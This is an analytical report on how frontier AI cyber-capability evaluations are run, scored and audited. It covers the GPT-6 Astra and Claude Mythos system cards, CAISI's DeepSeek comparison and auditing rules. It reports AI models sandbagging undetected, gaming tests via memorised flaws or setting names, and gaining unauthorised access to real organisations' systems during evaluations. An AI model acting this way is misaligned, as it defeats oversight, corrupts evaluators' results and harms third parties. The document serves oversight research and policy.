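How much of this a team needs depends on the model. A university usually gets the public version of a closed-weight model. That version has filters that block some harmful actions, and the developer may also notice them. AISI's incident involved models without those filters. An open-weight model may have no such protection, and one of them, GLM-5.3, can already build complete exploits. A small team could reasonably meet the standard for short, offline tests of open-weight models. It should not give them internet access during an attack test unless it can watch and interrupt every run.

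The publisher of a range cannot force users to take these precautions, but it can make them the default by blocking outside connections unless the user deliberately allows them, including a monitor that stops the run, and stating in every prompt which systems the agent may attack. Such instructions reduced but did not eliminate cheating in the tests by Kouremetis and colleagues.

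## Developers' own results and the auditors who check them

Developers usually release a frontier model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. They can test the model for longer than most outsiders can and in any configuration, but they also choose which results to publish. They have a reason to want high cyber scores, which make the model look capable, and a reason to want low ones, because high scores can lead to delays, regulation and expensive safeguards.

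### How a developer's cyber result is made

The developer chooses which tests to run. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped its internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, which had become saturated. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now relies on four public benchmarks, two private ones and expert judgement. Replacing saturated tests makes sense, but it ends the older series of scores. Readers can still compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also ran on the new tests.

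Developers also choose how to score repeated attempts. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each of the 41 browser flaws and combined the results, so one complete exploit earned full credit for that flaw. A model that succeeds in 40% of attempts at a flaw would get full credit for it about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). With this scoring, Astra got 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

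OpenAI explains in *GPT 5 6 August Updates* that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, and safety at the lowest setting it offers to users. But a better scaffold or a larger budget could still raise the capability score, so it is not a true upper bound. On ExploitGym, OpenAI limited the tokens but not the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier scored much higher on ExploitGym with six hours per task than with two, so scores from runs with different limits are hard to compare. OpenAI also used an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks instead of the original 898.

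These choices can produce very different scores on the same benchmark. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 tasks in SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, at least once in four attempts. The researchers who introduced the benchmark got 82.3%. Their figure falls to 57% if the tasks they could not grade, often because the model had refused, count as failures. Both results can be accurate, because OpenAI's is closer to the model's best performance and the researchers' is closer to what an outsider with ordinary access would see.

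Which version of the model is tested matters just as much. OpenAI notes that its published cyber results for Astra reflect the access it gives approved defenders, not the default product. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

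An outsider who ran an open attack test on Fable would get a score that is hard to interpret. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The score could therefore mix the work of two models. Anthropic also recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so a higher score for the newer version might only mean that the filters stopped it less often.

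Finally, the developer chooses how to present the result. In Anthropic's own CVE Rediscovery test, which contains 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Anthropic could correctly describe this as a lead of 8.3 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 10%, or a 44% reduction in missed flaws, from about 342 to about 190. These descriptions leave quite different impressions, and none of them shows how many of the flaws either model had read about in training.

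Developers sometimes correct their own mistakes. OpenAI changed Astra's published scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. An outsider reading the original card would have had little chance of noticing the error.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

The OpenAI card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared two days apart in September. The table lists OpenAI's cyber tests and the ones Anthropic names in its executive summary.

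| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro, SRE-Bench | ExploitBench, ExploitGym |
| The company's own tests | a newer version of ExploitBench, Sandbox Bench, expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | tests based on Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz, a project for finding bugs in open-source software |
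| Outside cyber testers | Irregular | none named in the summary |

Developers sometimes run a modified version of a public benchmark that is not itself public. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines. OpenAI decided that the benchmark's public grader could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added an AI agent to check. OpenAI reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer, and a fix could improve the test for everyone. Until the maintainer adopts the change, someone who runs the public version may get a different score from OpenAI's.

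OpenAI also has doubts about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory and received full credit. To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built a private version of the benchmark with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI hasn't published this version, but the flaws in it are public, so another team could build something similar.

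The private Sandbox Bench is harder to replace. It has 22 targets modelled on the kind of software OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the details private until the makers have fixed the flaws. Afterwards, the makers could at least confirm that the flaws were real.

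OpenAI and Anthropic mainly compare new models with their own earlier ones. In the cyber section of its card, OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's summary compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and Opus 5. These results help rank each company's own models, but they do not show which company's model is stronger. Both companies use ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but their scores are not fairly comparable because they run the tests with different budgets and scoring rules.

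A private test run by a third party may be a better common measure. OpenAI's card includes results from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, in which Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* lists the same test among those in Anthropic's June results. Irregular can use the same setup for both companies' models if both supply versions without safeguards.

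The cards also make claims about what models cannot do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, yet Anthropic sees no sign that Opus 5.5 can develop new kinds of attack. Tests that mostly use known flaws would only weakly support that conclusion. A model might also do worse on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when researchers told it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. None of this shows that either model held back in its cyber tests, but it does make failures, though not successes, less informative.

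### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The choice of benchmarks can change a conclusion even when nobody disputes the individual scores. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found in May 2026 that it was closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old. The table gives CAISI's scores. "Held out" marks the tests that CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated.

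| Benchmark | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | no | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | no | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | no | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | no | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |
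| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | no | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | no | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | no | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's model scored within 5 points of Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks, and was ahead on four of those. Nearly all of its deficit comes from the other three, where it trailed by 14 to 17 points. CAISI notes that DeepSeek's report included none of these three. But the close results on the other six are not strong evidence that the models are equal, because all three models scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

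CAISI combines each model's results into one score, giving equal weight to each of the five subject areas. Cyber therefore counts as much as mathematics, although cyber had one benchmark and mathematics had three. DeepSeek's model scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 199-point gap between DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.6 means that Opus has about three times the odds that DeepSeek's model has of solving a given task.

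The eight-month lag is an estimate of general capability, not of attack skill. CAISI's only cyber result was the 32% score, which it estimated from part of the benchmark. The American model GPT-5.4 mini also scored 32%. AISI's closed tests provide better evidence of the lag in attack skill, and they put DeepSeek's model five months behind on short tasks and further behind on the cyber range.

### Whether CAISI's cyber test is secret

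CAISI took the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond from Arizona State University's public training platform, so it is mostly wrong to describe the benchmark as private, as people sometimes do, which would make the cyber result impossible for outsiders to check. Judging by the name, the likely source is the university's collection of past competition tasks. pwn.college's *CTF Archive* describes the collection as open source and links to its public code. The paper *CTF Archive* (2025) explains that the project preserves hundreds of challenges from more than a decade of competitions in ready-to-use environments.

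CAISI's evaluation does not list the 285 tasks used, so outsiders cannot reproduce the exact score from that document. But a university could run DeepSeek's open-weight model on several hundred challenges from the same collection and see whether it again falls far behind the American models. The university would have to deal with refusals when testing the American models.

Solutions to old public challenges may have been in any of the models' training data. The gap CAISI reported would be too large if the American models had memorised more solutions than DeepSeek's, and too small if they had memorised fewer.

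### Whether a government can be a neutral evaluator

CAISI is an American agency reporting that American models lead Chinese ones. The United States treats AI as a competition with China, and a finding that China is behind can be used to argue for American policy. Two of the three benchmarks that produced most of the gap are not freely available, and CAISI built one of them, PortBench, itself. Readers in Beijing or Delhi have some reason to want better evidence than the agency's word.

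CAISI first answers that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. If so, it could not have searched for the tests on which DeepSeek's model did worst. But the set could still be unfair, because an agency could in good faith choose benchmarks that happen to favour the skills its own country's companies have worked on most. Outsiders also have to trust CAISI about when it made the commitment.

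CAISI's published method is a better answer. CAISI describes its formula, token budgets and agent software, and reports the score for each benchmark. Anyone who thinks the held-out tests are unfair can exclude them and look at the remaining scores, as the comparison of the six closer benchmarks shows. In May, CAISI also promised to describe PortBench and its own method of combining scores more fully. A description of PortBench would let outsiders judge whether it is a sensible test, but they would still need the tasks to check DeepSeek's 44%.

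Some of CAISI's findings also favoured DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark, and it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had discretion in the cost comparison too, because it chose the comparison model by its own rules and counted only tasks that both models solved. Still, an agency interested only in making the Chinese model look bad would probably have left that comparison out.

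The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI adds a second team, which makes an error in running the tests less likely. It does much less to answer the charge of national bias, because Britain is a close ally of the United States and both institutes depend on American companies for early access to models. The separate assessments of GLM-5.2 are more persuasive, because AISI used closed tasks and CAISI used public ones, and both matched the model to Claude Opus 4.6. Still, an evaluator in a country allied with neither the United States nor China would add more than a third report from either institute. It could begin with the public benchmarks and the open-weight Chinese models, which it could use without either government's permission.

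In early 2026, Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also objected to the lack of common testing standards between the British and American government institutes. Common standards would make results easier to compare and would stop a developer from quoting only the institute that gave it the more favourable result. But any flaw in the agreed method would affect every institute that used it, so some variety in methods is worth keeping.

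### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is a claim about level, so the wording of the threshold matters. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
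- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

For the first condition, OpenAI's main evidence comes from laboratory attacks on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised the model, Astra, for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra's attack on the browser first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the version people use. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

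These results are impressive, but two systems are too few to support the word "many". OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" tests of this kind but describes only these two, so readers can't tell how often the model failed. The company also withholds the products' names, which is sensible while the flaws may still be unfixed.

Irregular's results make the first condition look less certain. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra exploited unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may conflict partly because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day. OpenAI and Irregular may also define "hardened" differently. An auditor would need a definition before the test, and OpenAI's threshold does not include one.

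AISI's later result from Zero Energy mainly concerns the second condition. Given only a goal, Astra took over that hardened network in every completed run and developed its own methods, which fits the requirement for new strategies. AISI designed the range and ran the test itself, so the result supports the designation much more strongly than another result from OpenAI would have.

The result does not establish that Astra can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended company, because the models started inside the network, nobody was defending it and some Windows protections were off. It also doesn't test the first condition, because breaking into one simulated network is different from finding serious flaws in many products. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the result doesn't test the company's claim that they were good enough for release. The result appeared on 1 December,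 three months after the designation, which was too late to inform any decision about the launch.

The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's judgement that both the GPT-6.2 flagship and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are Critical. The outside support for that judgement, AISI's published results from Zero Energy, covers only the flagship.

Wrongly rating a model Critical would be less dangerous than wrongly rating it below that threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and added safeguards because of its assessment, so an error in that direction mostly affects the company and its customers. If a developer wrongly rates a model below the threshold, the public bears the risk. Auditors with limited time should therefore look most closely at models that developers have rated below Critical.

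Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. Haigh, of the NCSC, expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security. A university could then study, without a developer's permission, what that level of skill means in practice, but it still could not confirm what Astra could do in September 2026.

### What an independent auditor needs

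An auditor first needs access to the model with its safeguards off and enough time to run long attempts. The version tested should be the one the developer plans to release, or the developer should explain how it differs. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Using a stronger version makes a safety test more cautious, but it would be misleading in a comparison with a competitor's finished product.

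The auditor also needs the test environment, or an equally demanding one of its own. With only the developer's scores, it can check the arithmetic but can't look for leaked answers, faulty graders or targets that lack their normal protections, like the first browser in OpenAI's test. This inspection matters more for private tests than for public ones, because other users can't report faults in them.

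Transcripts can reveal problems that scores would not show. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records of past cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI read transcripts from one of its biology tests and found that early versions of Astra had worked out from the name of a setting how many correct answers each question had. An auditor without these records could not have found either problem.

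The freedom to publish matters because a developer can otherwise keep an unwelcome finding private. METR published an outside report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, four days before the company released Mythos 5.2, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes. The report estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. thezvi used it to argue that Anthropic's more reassuring judgement was too confident. The report concerned AI research rather than cyberattacks, but readers could debate the estimate only because METR had published it.

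Independent funding is the hardest requirement to meet. A company that pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Government funding avoids that problem but exposes the auditor to the political pressures that CAISI has faced. A levy on all large developers, with a separate body choosing the auditor, would weaken both kinds of influence. Free access to a model is a smaller favour than a fee, but an evaluator who needs it for every test still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

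### What laws and pledges provide

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does the most to give independent evaluators access to models. Developers that sign it agree to test their most capable models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, not the public, so regulators get much more information than outside researchers do.

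Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who may act as an auditor. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. A register would help a developer's customers find out who had checked a model, but it would not give the auditor access to the model. SB 813, in its original form, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits, which would give them a reason to accept an audit but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

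The White House accord of September 2026 covers six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An audit of internal controls can establish that a company followed its own testing procedure, but it does not verify the model's capabilities, which the procedure may have been too weak to reveal.

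Anthropic and OpenAI have made a more direct offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, where he is chief executive, to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see models before release, read transcripts as the tests run and notice when the company removes a result from a draft system card without saying so. But their access would depend on a pledge that the company could withdraw. A fixed term and a written right to publish would make the offer much more valuable, because evaluators could then report disagreements without first asking the company.
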